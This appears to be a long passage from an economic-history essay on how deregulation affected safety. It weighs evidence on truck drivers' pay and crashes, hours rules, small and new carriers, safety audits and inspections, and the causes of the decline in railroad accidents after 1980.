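In February 1997, J.B. Hunt, one of the largest truckload carriers, raised its drivers' wages by an average of 39 percent, hoping to reduce crashes and turnover. Belzer and colleagues obtained company records on 11,540 drivers, covering 13 months before the raise was announced and 13 months after it took effect. Drivers had crashes that did at least $200 of damage in 3.6 percent of the months they worked in the first period and 1.6 percent in the second.

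The company changed much more than pay. It had hired and trained beginners at low wages, but it now looked for experienced drivers and kept only those who met its standards. It also introduced safety bonuses and promised to get drivers home when they asked. The average age of its drivers rose from 38 to nearly 42. Replacing beginners would probably have produced some of the decline in crashes, however the company did it.

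Belzer and colleagues also compared carriers with each other and surveyed individual drivers. Their estimates of the effect of pay vary widely:

| Comparison | Change in crashes with 10 percent higher pay |
| --- | --- |
| 102 truckload carriers in 1998 | 5 percent fewer |
| Drivers in the truck stop survey | 21 percent less likely |
| J.B. Hunt drivers with different starting pay | 34 percent less likely |
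| J.B. Hunt drivers with different raises | 6 percent less likely |

The 34 percent figure is probably a poor guide to what a raise would do, because starting pay at J.B. Hunt depended heavily on experience and the main analysis had no experience data for many drivers. The 21 percent figure comes from a model that was not statistically significant overall. In the comparison of carriers, those with more unpaid time per mile had more crashes, as the theory predicts. But when Ryley and Belzer repeated the comparison with 2018 data, carriers with above-average pay rates had more crashes. They suspected this was because they had no measure of unpaid time for that year.

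### Better drivers or more careful ones

A raise can reduce a carrier's crashes by attracting and keeping safer drivers, which Belzer and colleagues call sorting, or by giving each driver a stronger incentive to be careful. They argue that the difference may not matter for public policy because roads become safer either way. That seems right for incentives but only partly so for sorting. If J.B. Hunt hired safe drivers away from its competitors, the competitors had to replace them, perhaps with the beginners J.B. Hunt no longer wanted. Sorting makes the whole industry safer only if better pay brings in safe drivers from other work or keeps them from leaving trucking.

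Comparing carriers, or drivers at different wages, can't separate these explanations. Following the same drivers through a raise comes closer, because their temperament and ability stay mostly the same. In *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006) did this at J.B. Hunt, adjusting for drivers' experience before and after they joined. Drivers who stayed through the raise had fewer crashes afterward, which suggests that incentives had some effect. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced drivers.

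The study had no comparison group, so the drivers who stayed may have improved because of the company's other changes. Their improvement also explains little of the total decline in crashes. Drivers who received the raise worked roughly a quarter of the driver-months in the second period. If each 10 percent of extra pay cut their risk by 6 percent, the average raise cut it by about a fifth, which would have lowered the company's overall crash rate by only about 5 percent. The actual rate fell by more than half. The new drivers may also have been more careful because the job was worth keeping, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether this was so or they were better drivers to begin with.

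Faulkiner and Belzer (2019), in *Returns to compensation in trucking*, compared drivers hired under two pay systems at a large truckload carrier and found more evidence of sorting. Higher wages for experienced drivers led more of them to stay, and experienced drivers had lower average crash costs. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* reports that carriers in counties where truckers are relatively well paid tend to have fewer crashes. This fits the idea that good pay attracts better people to trucking, but carriers in those counties may differ in other ways.

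A carrier could learn more by raising pay at randomly chosen terminals a year before the others, while keeping its other policies the same. Comparing drivers already employed at the two groups of terminals would show the effect of incentives, and comparing drivers hired afterward would show much of the effect on recruitment.

### What the National Academies could not test

Congress asked for a study of how pay affects truck safety, and the National Academies published it in October 2024. The committee wanted to compare pay by the mile with pay by the hour, but found too few long-distance truckload drivers on hourly pay to do so. Hourly drivers often have regular routes and sleep at home, which could make them safer however they are paid. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration does not collect data on wages, and the committee found no public data on how individual carriers pay their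 drivers.

The committee used data on violations and crashes at 1,365 large carriers from 2009 to 2022 to compare carriers that relied on employees with carriers that leased trucks from owner-operators. Fleets made up entirely of owner-operators had 32 percent more hours violations and 27 percent more maintenance violations than fleets of employees, but about 5 percent fewer injury crashes. The fleets probably differ in more than pay, including how experienced their drivers are. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using violations as a substitute for crashes, as GAO had to do in its study of driver pay.

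The committee also asked two researchers to analyze an earlier survey that had matched drivers who crashed with drivers who had not. They found that crash risk differed by method of pay. But few drivers had responded, and drivers were matched on little besides years of experience.

The committee found no convincing evidence that the method or level of pay causes fatigue, and it concluded that the available data could not show whether pay methods affect safety. An October 2024 opinion piece in *Land Line*, the magazine of an owner-operators' association, called the study "a dud". But the committee's skepticism about cause and effect seems justified, because a productive, well-managed carrier may both pay more and have fewer crashes. Still, the committee's findings do not rule out an effect of pay.

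The committee could not imagine a feasible and ethical randomized trial of truckers' pay. Economists have run one with bicycle couriers, raising their pay per delivery by 25 percent for four weeks. Only some of the couriers responded by easing off after earning a certain amount in a day. A trial with truckers would raise harder ethical questions because it would measure crashes on public roads.

### Waiting time and electronic logs

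The trucking industry usually defines detention as waiting more than two hours to load or unload. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General estimated in 2018 that an extra 15 minutes at the average stop raises the expected crash rate by 6.2 percent. It also estimated that detention reduces truckload drivers' earnings by $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, according to the Mid-America Freight Coalition (2024).

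The estimate for crashes is weak. The National Academies note that the data on waiting came from only 28 carriers and that the analysis did not adjust for carrier size, although small carriers tend to crash more. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, FMCSA said at the time that any conclusion would be premature. FMCSA later commissioned a larger study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, planned to cover about 80 carriers and 2,500 drivers.

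Paying drivers for time spent waiting might help even if the waits don't get shorter. *Safe rates and unpaid labor* (2020) found that long-haul drivers in a national survey who were paid for non-driving work worked fewer hours, but it did not measure crashes.

The government has also tried to enforce the limits on hours more strictly by requiring most long-distance trucks, since December 2017, to have electronic logging devices. These record when the truck is moving and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. Inspectors found hours violations in 1.17 percent of inspections before the requirement and in 0.77 percent after it took full effect, a drop of about a third. But speeding violations increased. This is unsurprising, because drivers who are paid by the mile and can no longer add hours can still earn more by driving faster. Drivers can also still record unpaid work as rest, because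 the devices detect only driving. The National Academies therefore question whether the devices made trucking safer overall.

In 2020 the government loosened some of the limits on drivers' hours. FMCSA later studied whether the link between hours violations and crashes had changed, but did not conclude that the new rules had caused more crashes, according to CCJ's *FMCSA stops short of saying 2020 HOS changes caused more crashes* (2026). Hours violations rose from about 410,000 in 2023 to more than 500,000 in 2025. This is weak evidence that drivers were working longer, because stricter enforcement may explain some of the increase.

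### How much the pay cut could have mattered

The estimates in *Paying for Safety* give a rough idea of how the pay cut after 1980 might have affected crashes. If the comparison of 102 carriers showed the true effect of pay, a 14 percent cut would have raised the crash rate by about 8 percent. The estimate based on starting pay at J.B. Hunt implies an increase of about two-thirds.

The fatal crash rate for trucks fell by 16 percent from 1980 to 1985. For the larger estimate to be right, other improvements would have had to cut the rate in half, which is hard to believe when the rate for passenger vehicles fell by 25 percent. For the smaller estimate, they would have had to cut it by about 22 percent, which is plausible. Lower pay could therefore explain much of the difference between the truck and passenger vehicle declines, but so could the decline in drunk driving.

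## New trucking firms and the safety rules that replaced entry control

Many of the carriers that hired drivers at lower wages after 1980 were new and had only a few trucks. New firms may have crashed more often than established ones, but they drove too few miles to change the national rate by much. Congress responded to fears about new firms with inspections, safety ratings and a national truck driver's license. By 1992 these measures had probably lowered the truck crash rate by 5 to 12 percent. That is a small part of the total decline, but it might have offset much of the harm from competition.

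### The screen that entry control had provided

Savage argues that limits on entry had implicitly regulated safety, so the government had to write explicit rules once the limits were gone. The ICC had turned away many would-be truckers without inspecting their trucks, which left federal safety staff with fewer firms to monitor.

Entry control also made it easier for failing carriers to leave the industry. According to Moses and Savage, regulated firms with high costs or poor service earned low returns, and better-run companies bought them for their certificates. Once the certificates lost their value, the owner of a failing carrier had little to sell except the trucks, and may have had more reason to keep running them in poor condition.

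Entry control was a crude screen, however, because it kept out careful applicants along with careless ones and covered less than half of trucking. Moses and Savage (1995), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of United States Motor Carrier Safety Programs*, found that about 68 percent of the carriers that got the lowest federal safety rating in 1990 and 1991 were private carriers, which haul their own company's goods. Private carriers had never needed an ICC certificate, so entry control would not have stopped most of the firms in this group, though the private carriers drove less than half of the group's miles.

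### Accidents in a firm's first years

Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara studied new entrants, meaning carriers in their first years of operation, for the 1987 Northwestern conference. Firms founded in 1985 had 0.246 accidents per million miles that year, about 47 percent more than the 0.167 for firms founded in 1980 and 1981. Corsi and Fanara saw this as a learning curve, in which a firm's accident rate falls quickly as it gains experience.

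These two figures come from different firms in the same year, so they don't show that any firm improved. The most dangerous new firms may have closed before 1985. A failure rate of 5 percent a year would have closed roughly a fifth of the firms founded in 1980 and 1981 by then. In that case, if the whole group had started at 0.246 accidents per million miles and no firm had improved, the firms that closed would need to have had a rate of about 0.56, more than three times that of the survivors. That seems high, so firms probably improved somewhat with experience, but if more firms closed, the difference between their rate and the survivors' could be smaller. Firms that entered soon after deregulation may also have differed from those that entered in 1985, because some of the earlier entrants had probably hauled exempt freight for years.

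Corsi and Fanara could not link the new firms' extra accidents to safety violations. This slightly weakens the view that new firms crashed because they neglected safety rules. Driver inexperience might explain the accidents better, since a driver can follow every rule and still misjudge a curve.

These rates mean little on their own. GAO found 1.13 accidents per million miles among large carriers in the same period, and some later studies give rates of 3 to 5. Much of the variation comes from which accidents each study counts. Moses and Savage estimate that truckers have about five accidents of any kind for each one serious enough to report to the government. They also estimate that carriers fail to report about a third of the accidents they should, so rates based on carriers' filings are lower than those inspectors collect on visits. Even this underreporting would not fully explain a rate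 as low as 0.167. Comparing new firms with older ones is more useful than either group's rate alone, provided both groups reported their accidents equally well.

A larger study found the opposite. Moses and Savage analyzed 13,053 carriers that federal inspectors had visited between 1986 and 1989, and studied firm age among the two-thirds that were incorporated. After adjusting for mileage, type of freight and the answers firms gave to inspectors, they found that a firm twice as old as another had about 12 percent more accidents and 4 percent more deaths and injuries. They suggest that new firms may take extra care because they have to build a reputation.

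This result is hard to interpret because the study would treat a business as new even if its owner had driven trucks for ten years before incorporating. Adjusting for firms' safety practices could also hide part of what firms learn from experience. Even so, the result makes the learning curve less certain than Corsi and Fanara's figures suggest.

The effect of new firms on the national accident rate depends on how much they drive. If they have 47 percent more accidents per mile and account for 5 percent of truck miles, they raise the rate by about 2.4 percent. Moses and Savage thought in 1987 that the effect would soon be too small to detect, because fewer firms would enter each year. But entry remained common. *What a Difference a Quarter-Century Makes*, a review by Freund, an FMCSA specialist, puts the number of new carriers at 40,000 to 50,000 a year by about 2009. Most of these firms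 probably had very few trucks.

### Carriers with one truck

Small carriers are easier to study than new ones because the government records fleet size. The table uses accident rates that federal inspectors had collected by the early 1990s and Moses and Savage's estimates of the number of firms of each size and how far their trucks drove. It counts only accidents that involved a death, a serious injury or more than $4,400 of property damage.

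| Trucks in fleet | Number of firms | Share of miles | Accidents per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 106,943 | 3% | 1.51 |
| 2–3 | 72,166 | 7% | 0.84 |
| 4–6 | 36,673 | 7% | 0.77 |
| 7–11 | 19,583 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 12–20 | 10,163 | 7% | 0.64 |
| 21–1,500 | 12,068 | 54% | 0.61 |
| More than 1,500 | 86 | 15% | 0.64 |

One-truck carriers had more than twice the accident rate of the largest firms, while the rate for carriers with two or three trucks was only about 30 percent higher than the largest firms' rate. But if every one-truck carrier had matched the largest firms, the industry would have had only about 4 percent fewer accidents. A large influx of very small carriers could therefore have little effect on the national figures, even if those carriers were quite dangerous to others on the road.

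Accident rates also differed by type of freight. Among firms that drove less than 50,000 miles a year, those hauling general freight had 11.2 accidents of any kind per million miles, compared with 3.6 for the others. Moses and Savage think the best small truckers specialize and build a reputation with regular customers, while poor ones end up hauling full loads for shippers they may never see again.

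More recent data are harder to interpret. *A Firm Size and Safety Performance Profile of the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry* (Cantor 2014) used federal records from June 2014. Inspectors had found violations serious enough to stop the truck in 27 percent of inspections at one-truck carriers and 15 percent at carriers with more than 90 trucks. Serious driver violations were also more common at one-truck carriers, at 8.6 percent compared with 3.1 percent. But one-truck carriers had fewer crashes per truck, about 0.022 compared with 0.037 at the largest carriers.

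Large carriers' trucks probably drive farther, which would explain why these carriers have more crashes per truck. Cantor found that crashes per mile also rose with fleet size, but carriers report their own mileage and often leave old figures in the register. The register may also include many one-truck firms that no longer operate, which would make small carriers look safer than they are. Defunct firms don't affect the violation figures, since inspectors can only stop trucks that are on the road. Those figures make it likely that small carriers still have worse equipment, but they aren't good evidence that small carriers still crash twice as often.

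### The laws that followed

The first replacement for entry control was the insurance requirement in the Motor Carrier Act itself. The $750,000 minimum for ordinary freight still applied in 2025, although consumer prices had roughly quadrupled since 1980. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $2.9 million. The minimum was low even in 1992, when Moses and Savage valued one death in a truck accident at about $2.8 million.

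In 1982 the Surface Transportation Assistance Act created federal grants that pay 80 percent of what states spend on enforcing truck safety rules. States used most of the money for roadside inspections, which grew from about 200,000 in 1984 to 1.3 million in 1989 and nearly 3.5 million in 2008. In a full inspection, an officer checks the brakes, lights, tires and steering, then the driver's license, hours and sobriety. The officer can order a truck or driver "out of service", which means neither can continue until the problem is fixed. In 1991 inspectors put about a third of the interstate trucks they examined out of service.

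The Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984 required the government to inspect every interstate carrier and strengthened its powers to punish violations. It also required states to adopt compatible rules, including yearly truck inspections. When federal inspectors began a much larger program of visits in October 1986, they had never visited about 185,000 of the industry's more than 200,000 firms. They rated each carrier satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory.

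For years, the lowest rating did not automatically stop a carrier from operating. Under a 1991 rule, a carrier of passengers or dangerous goods with that rating had 45 days to improve or stop. Carriers of ordinary freight had no similar deadline until 2000, when they were given 60 days. Before then, Chrysler and the Department of Defense were already hiring only carriers with satisfactory ratings, so the ratings gave large shippers an easy way to reward safety.

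In 1986, some states still let anyone with an ordinary car license drive a tractor-trailer, and drivers could spread their convictions across licenses from several states. That year, Congress passed the Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which limited drivers to one license and set national standards for license tests. Rules on drug testing followed in 1988, and the license test standards took full effect in April 1992.

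In the 1990s, new rules required equipment including antilock brakes and reflective strips on trailers. A government study estimated that the strips reduced crashes in which other vehicles hit the side or rear of a trailer by 29 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that any single truck rule worked, but most of these rules came too late to explain the decline in the 1980s.

A 1988 rule let a trucking firm start work and notify the government up to 90 days later. The Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act of 1999 moved truck safety to a new agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), and called for closer supervision of new carriers. From 2002, new carriers had an 18-month trial period that included a safety audit, and they could lose their registration if they lacked basic safety controls. FMCSA made the audit harder to pass in 2008.

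The agency also used a computer system, SafeStat, to choose which carriers to investigate. SafeStat combined up to 30 months of data on accidents, drivers, vehicles and management. In 2010 FMCSA replaced it with a system that relies more on roadside inspections and scores carriers in seven areas, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance.

### Whether audits made carriers safer

The main evaluation of the new enforcement is Moses and Savage's cost-benefit study, published in shorter form in 1997. It found that the benefits of safety audits were about four times their cost.

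An initial audit took two or three hours. The inspector asked a manager up to 75 questions, such as whether the firm had a policy for monitoring speed, but did not look at any trucks. If the firm did badly, inspectors were supposed to return for a much longer review that could lead to fines. About 2,160 firms a year received an unsatisfactory rating. Of those that inspectors revisited, 91 percent had improved their rating, and the accident rate of the improved firms had fallen by 43 percent.

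Moses and Savage estimated that improving this many firms would prevent 1,500 accidents of all kinds in the first year. They assumed that 5 percent of the firms would close each year, that the improvement would fade by 0.7 percent a year, and that future benefits should be discounted at 7 percent. Over time, one year's audits then prevent the equivalent of

1,500 × r ÷ (1 − r) ≈ 11,200 accidents, where r = 0.95 × 0.993 ÷ 1.07

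At about $118,000 an accident, that comes to $1.3 billion in 1992 prices. The costs were $331 million, mostly from an assumed 6 percent increase in what improved firms spent on running their trucks. The government itself spent only $30 million.

The 43 percent figure is the weak point. An unsatisfactory firm had a reportable accident about once every three years, so if inspectors tend to visit firms that have just had one, most of those firms will have none the next year even if they change nothing. Moses and Savage reply that 442 of 518 poorly performing firms had no reportable accident in the year before their audit. This doesn't settle the matter, because the other 76 firms account for all of the group's accidents in that year.

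They also point to their 1992 study, which used firms' improved answers on a second audit to predict a 30 percent fall in accidents. But they got that figure by counting only the questions on which a bad answer was associated with more accidents. With all the questions included, the model predicted a 40 percent rise. A version based on the overall ratings predicted a fall of about 10 percent.

If the 10 percent figure is right and firms still spent as much, the benefits would be about 1.4 times the costs instead of four times. Audits still look worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

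On many of the audit's questions, firms with worse answers had fewer accidents. Inspectors told Moses and Savage that many small firms were safe but didn't know which records to keep, while larger ones could produce the right paperwork whether or not they followed the practices it described. Some questions did help identify dangerous firms. Carriers that failed to file accident reports had 48 percent more accidents, and those that kept track of drivers' hours tended to have better safety records.

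### Whether roadside inspections are worth the delay

Roadside inspections did less well in the cost-benefit study. A typical truck from a medium-sized or large carrier would drive about 12,500 miles in the three months after a brake repair and, at about 4 accidents per million miles, have 0.05 accidents. If brake defects cause 11 percent of accidents, repairing the brakes on about 180 trucks would prevent one accident in that time.

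Inspections returned $1.26 for each dollar of cost under favorable assumptions and 87 cents under more moderate ones. Carriers bore most of the cost. Their trucks lost about 600,000 hours to the inspections and another 1.1 million hours waiting for repairs.

The answer depends heavily on how many accidents bad brakes cause. Federal researchers had suggested that brakes might play a part in as many as 35 percent, but Moses and Savage objected that the figure included accidents in which drivers were speeding or following too closely. In Oregon, 41 percent of tractor-trailers in accidents had defects serious enough for an inspector to stop them, but investigators blamed defects for only 13 percent of accidents.

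Corsi, Grimm and colleagues (2014) later found that inspecting medium-sized trucks (10,001 to 26,000 pounds) produced $8.86 in benefits for every dollar of program costs. The studies' results may differ partly because they count different parties' costs. If Moses and Savage had counted only government spending, their two estimates would have been about $3.70 and $2.50.

Fear of inspection might also lead other carriers to fix their trucks. Serious vehicle violations per inspection fell by 8 to 15 percent between 1989–90 and 1991–92, but officers also did 40 percent more inspections of the same firms. If officers inspect the worst-looking trucks first, additional inspections will lower the average number of violations even if carriers fix nothing.

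Moses and Savage doubted that many firms would improve out of fear. They calculated that raising safety standards immediately would cost a bad carrier $1,200 per truck, while waiting for an audit would cost $650 plus $984 per truck. A carrier with ten trucks would pay $12,000 to improve now and about $10,500 to wait. Only carriers with three trucks or fewer would save money by acting early, and even they might not have the cash. Moses and Savage therefore assumed that deterrence added only about a quarter to the direct effect of the two programs. This raised the moderate estimate for inspections to $1.27 per dollar.

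### How dangerous carriers avoid detection

There have always been too few inspectors for the number of trucking firms. By 1990, inspectors had returned to only 61 percent of the carriers they had rated unsatisfactory. The courts convicted about 500 carriers a year, with an average penalty of $4,000. Truckers called the first audit the "social hour". In 2019, federal and state investigators completed fewer than 12,000 full reviews of more than 567,000 interstate carriers, or about one for every 50 carriers.

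Computer scoring is meant to direct investigators to the right firms. Small carriers have the worst accident rate, but they are the hardest to score because there is little data on each one. At the accident rate in the table, a one-truck carrier driving 22,000 miles a year would have a reportable accident about once every 30 years. Moses and Savage estimated that a truck could expect one roadside inspection every five years. At that rate, a one-truck carrier would have about a 60 percent chance of no inspections during the 30 months that SafeStat covered.

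Combining audit and roadside inspection results helps identify riskier firms. In a study of 20,000 firms, Savage and Moses found that the 2.5 percent that did badly in both had twice the average crash rate of the others. Identifying this group is useful for choosing which firms to visit, but most firms that will crash are not in it. GAO found in 2014 that carriers broke many of the rules used in the newer scoring system too rarely to show whether violations predicted crashes.

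In 1987 Moses and Savage proposed giving shippers access to carriers' accident records so they could avoid dangerous firms. The newer system published scores that largely served this purpose, but in 2015 Congress ordered FMCSA to stop showing the public how freight carriers ranked.

A carrier with a bad record can close and register again under another name. Truckers call these firms "chameleon carriers". Under the ICC, an owner who lost a certificate could not easily get another, but open entry makes it easy to start over with a clean record. GAO reported in 2012 that 1,136 new applicants in 2010 showed signs of being an old carrier under a new name, up from 759 in 2005. About 18 percent of such applicants had a severe crash, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. Differences in fleet size may explain some of the gap. These carriers also make it harder to measure how safety improves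 with experience, because some "new" firms with poor records may have owners with years in the business.

### Registration, ratings and licenses in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, FMCSA tried to make it harder for carriers to change names by checking the identity of people who applied to register. It also planned to move carriers to a new registration system, Motus, during 2026 and to identify each carrier by a single number. Identity checks should stop some fraud, but an owner can still register a new company through a relative.

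The rating system changed less. In 2023 FMCSA asked for comments on replacing the three ratings with a single finding that a carrier is unfit, but it had not adopted a replacement by the end of 2025. In late 2024 it announced a simpler version of its computer scoring.

Driver licensing has changed the most. New drivers have had to complete approved training since 2022, and in December 2025 the government moved to remove nearly 3,000 training providers from its approved list. In June 2025 inspectors began ordering drivers out of service if they could not speak and read enough English. An emergency rule that September barred most foreign drivers without certain work visas from getting or renewing commercial licenses, but a federal appeals court suspended it in November. In its notice of the rule, the government acknowledged that it lacked good evidence linking a driver's country of residence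 to crashes. The rule is therefore a poor substitute for the direct skill checks that the 1986 law introduced.

### How much of the decline enforcement explains

Increased enforcement cannot explain the fall in the fatal accident rate for combination trucks in the first years after deregulation, because the extra federal spending on it had not yet begun. In the figures Moses and Savage used, the rate fell from 62.0 per billion miles in 1980 to 51.7 in 1984. FMCSA's later figures show a smaller early decline with the same timing.

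The rate then fell to 30.5 in 1992. Moses and Savage compared it first with the earlier trend and then with the rate for other vehicles. They found it was 8 to 12 percent lower than expected, and the difference grew with spending on enforcement. They had only 16 years of data, and spending rose sharply just as the new license and other rules were introduced, so the method can't separate the effects of the spending from those of the rules. Their 1992 study, with data through 1989, had found no improvement beyond the existing trend.

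Adding up the effects on individual firms gave a smaller estimate, with audits and inspections, including their deterrent effect, reducing accidents by about 5 percent in 1992. Moses and Savage attributed the other 3 to 7 percent to the commercial license, other safety programs and better trucks. The 5 percent may be too high, because it relies on the 43 percent improvement after audits and the favorable assumptions about inspections.

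Without a reduction of 5 to 12 percent, the fatal accident rate in 1992 would have been about 32 to 35 per billion miles, still 44 to 48 percent below the 1980 rate. The actual decline was 51 percent. Most of the decline therefore had another cause, probably the changes that made all traffic safer.

Enforcement could still have hidden some harm from competition. Rough estimates suggest that financial distress and lower pay increased crashes by about 5 and 8 percent, respectively, and new or very small firms might have added a few percent more. These effects overlap, so their sum is probably too high, but they are about as large as the benefit of the new safety measures. Trucks' safety record also fell behind that of other traffic in the early 1980s and caught up after enforcement grew, which fits this explanation. Savage concludes that stronger oversight can prevent a decline in safety even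 when deregulation causes safety problems. This seems plausible for trucking, though the national figures would look much the same if competition had done almost no harm.

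## Why railroads became safer after 1980

Train accidents declined much more than truck crashes. The largest American freight railroads had about 23 accidents per million train miles in 1978 and fewer than 4 in 2013, a fall of 84 percent. The figures come from a 2016 study by Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin, which McLaughlin later submitted to the railroads' economic regulator in *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties* (2022).

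Researchers mostly agree that the railroads repaired their track and did less sorting of cars in yards, but why they did so is disputed. Railroads credit the money they earned after the Staggers Act, while federal safety regulators give much of the credit to their own inspectors. The statistical studies give somewhat more support to the railroads' explanation, but none cleanly separates the effect of the earnings from that of the inspections, and the accident rate started to fall before the Act could have had any effect.

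### Track the railroads stopped repairing

Railroads had been getting safer for decades before the 1960s. But according to Savage's *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (1998), the death rate among railroad employees rose 16 percent between 1960 and 1970, and their injury rate rose 75 percent. The number of accidents per ton-mile caused by bad track doubled between 1966 and 1974. Savage blames the railroads' poor finances, which led them to put off track repairs.

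A railroad can cut spending on track maintenance for years before anyone outside the company notices. Ties rot and rails wear gradually, so a well-kept line stays usable long after the railroad stops replacing them. In a paper for the Transportation Research Forum (1998), Savage calls this a particularly insidious way of cheating customers, because shippers took years to detect that safety was declining. They would not have learned of the decline in time from accident records either.

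The ICC's limits on closing lines made the problem worse, because railroads could stop maintaining branch lines that they were not allowed to close. By the late 1970s, the industry had postponed an estimated $6.6 billion of maintenance.

Ellig and McLaughlin also apply the bankruptcy argument to these railroads, citing Golbe's 1983 study *Product Safety in a Regulated Industry*. But a shortage of cash alone would have had the same effect.

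Railroads were also putting heavier freight cars on this deteriorating track. Derailments from broken rails rose sharply while trains were carrying more flammable liquids, pressurized gases and corrosive chemicals. In 1969, tank cars ruptured in a series of accidents that were disastrous for people who lived beside the tracks.

### The 1970 safety law

Congress responded with the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, which gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) power over all areas of railroad safety. Until then the industry had mostly written its own rules. The tank car accidents were one reason for the law, but railroad unions also wanted it, partly because their members were losing jobs. Former senior FRA officials told Savage that the agency also wanted to act before the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates most workplaces, could take the lead.

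FRA started with track, setting up six classes, each with detailed engineering requirements and a maximum speed. A railroad with bad track could comply by repairing it or by running its trains more slowly.

The new standards did not make railroads safer at first. Track-caused accidents per mile of track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, several years after FRA wrote the rules. This may be partly because the agency hired few inspectors until late in the decade, and partly because bankrupt railroads could not afford new rail even if they were fined.

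### An improvement that began before the Staggers Act

Track-caused accidents peaked in 1978 and had fallen to about a quarter of that level by the mid-1990s. The rate for all collisions and derailments followed nearly the same path. According to GAO's *Rail Transportation* (1997), accidents fell fastest before 1987. The order of events matters for deciding what caused the decline:

| When | What changed |
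| --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | FRA writes the first federal track standards |
| 1976 | The 4R Act loosens some economic controls |
| Late 1970s | Switching starts to fall as a share of train miles |
| 1978 | Federal track inspections start to rise sharply, and track-caused accidents peak |
| October 1980 | Carter signs the Staggers Act |
| 1982 | Capital spending per mile of track starts to rise |

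The Staggers Act cannot explain the improvement between 1978 and 1980. The increase in inspections and the 4R Act fit the timing better, although the 4R Act changed much less than the Staggers Act did. Federal subsidies may also have helped. Barnekov's *Railroad Deregulation*, which favors the 1980 reform, mentions many billions of dollars in subsidies before the reform, some of which probably paid for track repairs.

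The Staggers Act may still have made railroads safer. Railroads could not have kept repairing their track for two decades without earning more money, and subsidies on that scale might not have lasted. But researchers who compare the years before 1981 with the years after will tend to credit the Act with any improvement that was already under way.

### Less switching

Switching means moving cars around a yard to break up trains and put together new ones. According to Savage, about 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings, where the track is usually worse. Switching fell from about 30 percent of train miles in the mid-1970s to 13 percent in the mid-1990s, and to about 11 percent by 2003.

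A rough calculation shows how much this could have mattered. Suppose 65 percent of accidents in the mid-1990s came from switching, which made up 13 percent of train miles. A mile of switching was then about 12 times as likely to produce an accident as any other mile:

(65 ÷ 13) ÷ (35 ÷ 87) ≈ 12

If a switching mile had remained 12 times as likely to produce an accident as any other train mile, as in the mid-1970s, reducing switching from 30 percent to 13 percent of train miles would have lowered the accident rate by about 44 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because some accidents in yards and sidings involve trains that are not switching. McLaughlin calculates that in 2019 an hour of switching was 3.7 times as likely to produce an accident as an hour of normal train operation. With a ratio of 3.7 instead of 12, the reduction would be 25 percent. That is probably too low, because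 a switching locomotive covers few miles in an hour, which makes the ratio per mile higher than the ratio per hour.

The accident rate fell by about 75 percent. Even if less switching lowered it by 44 percent, the accident risk on each kind of mile must also have fallen by more than half.

Deregulation contributed to the decline in switching. Railroads increasingly used unit trains, which carry a single commodity such as coal from origin to destination without sorting on the way. ICC rules had limited their use. The rules had also let shippers make one railroad hand their cars over to another, even when the first could have carried them the whole way. Mergers after 1980 eliminated some of the remaining transfers. But switching was already declining before the Act, and the growth of coal traffic would probably have led to more unit trains even under the old rules.

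### Money or inspectors

Savage attributes the fall in track-caused accidents in the 1980s directly to the rise in capital spending. Railroads say they spent more because they could finally afford to. According to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, a federal summary, the industry's return on investment had risen to around 7 percent two decades after the Act. Between 1980 and 2002, railroads spent $364 billion improving and maintaining their track and equipment.

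Safety regulators at the Federal Railroad Administration accept that having more money helped the railroads become safer, but say their inspectors made the railroads spend it on track. In 1995 they told Congress that after deregulation the railroads "simply had the money" to respond to the agency's promptings. The money and the inspectors may both have mattered. Pressure from regulators achieved little in the 1970s, when the railroads were poor, and without inspectors the railroads might later have paid more of their money to shareholders.

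The effects of track spending and federal inspections on railroad safety are hard to separate statistically because the two rose and fell together from the early 1980s until the mid-1990s. If both rose by 10 percent a year while accidents fell by 8 percent, for example, the figures would fit equally well whether spending caused all of the decline, inspections caused all of it, or each caused half. Savage (1999), in *Railroad Safety and Public Policy*, concludes that econometrics cannot separate the effects of spending, inspections and reduced switching. Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, also found it difficult to tell whether safety regulation or better finances had done more to improve safety.

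Closing lines makes the figures harder still to interpret. A railroad that spends $100 million a year on 10,000 miles of track spends $10,000 a mile. If it closes its worst 2,000 miles and keeps the same budget, spending rises to $12,500 a mile and the closed track no longer causes accidents. FRA and industry officials similarly told GAO that railroads had concentrated more investment on a smaller network. They also credited better technology and a more scientific approach to preventing injuries.

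Scott Dennis tried to separate the causes in *Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates* (2002), using data from 1983 to 1994. The study used a production function, which economists normally use to estimate how much labor and machinery each add to a factory's output. Dennis treated safety as the output and included track investment and federal regulation among the inputs. More investment was associated with a statistically significant reduction in track accidents. Regulation had no significant effect, whether measured by inspections, violations or the defects inspectors found.

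These results are weaker evidence against inspections than they seem. If an inspector's visit leads a railroad to replace its ties, the money spent counts as investment. Comparing railroads with the same investment then hides the main way inspections could work, as Ellig and McLaughlin also point out. Inspectors may also spend more time on bad track, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. And because the data start in 1983, they exclude the sharp increase in inspections after 1978. Dennis and Savage are also not entirely independent sources, because Dennis was a senior economist at the railroads' trade association in the late 1990s and first encouraged Savage to write the 1998 book.

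Critics have better evidence about FRA's inspections. GAO found in 1982 that fines were fairly small and could take up to two years to assess, so senior managers rarely heard about violations. Inspections mainly led railroads to fix individual defects rather than change how they maintained their track. Railroad managers complained that crews had to leave planned work to follow an inspector and replace missing spikes. Savage adds that federal rules never governed the design of railroad bridges, yet no major bridge had collapsed since the 1940s except because of floods or collisions.

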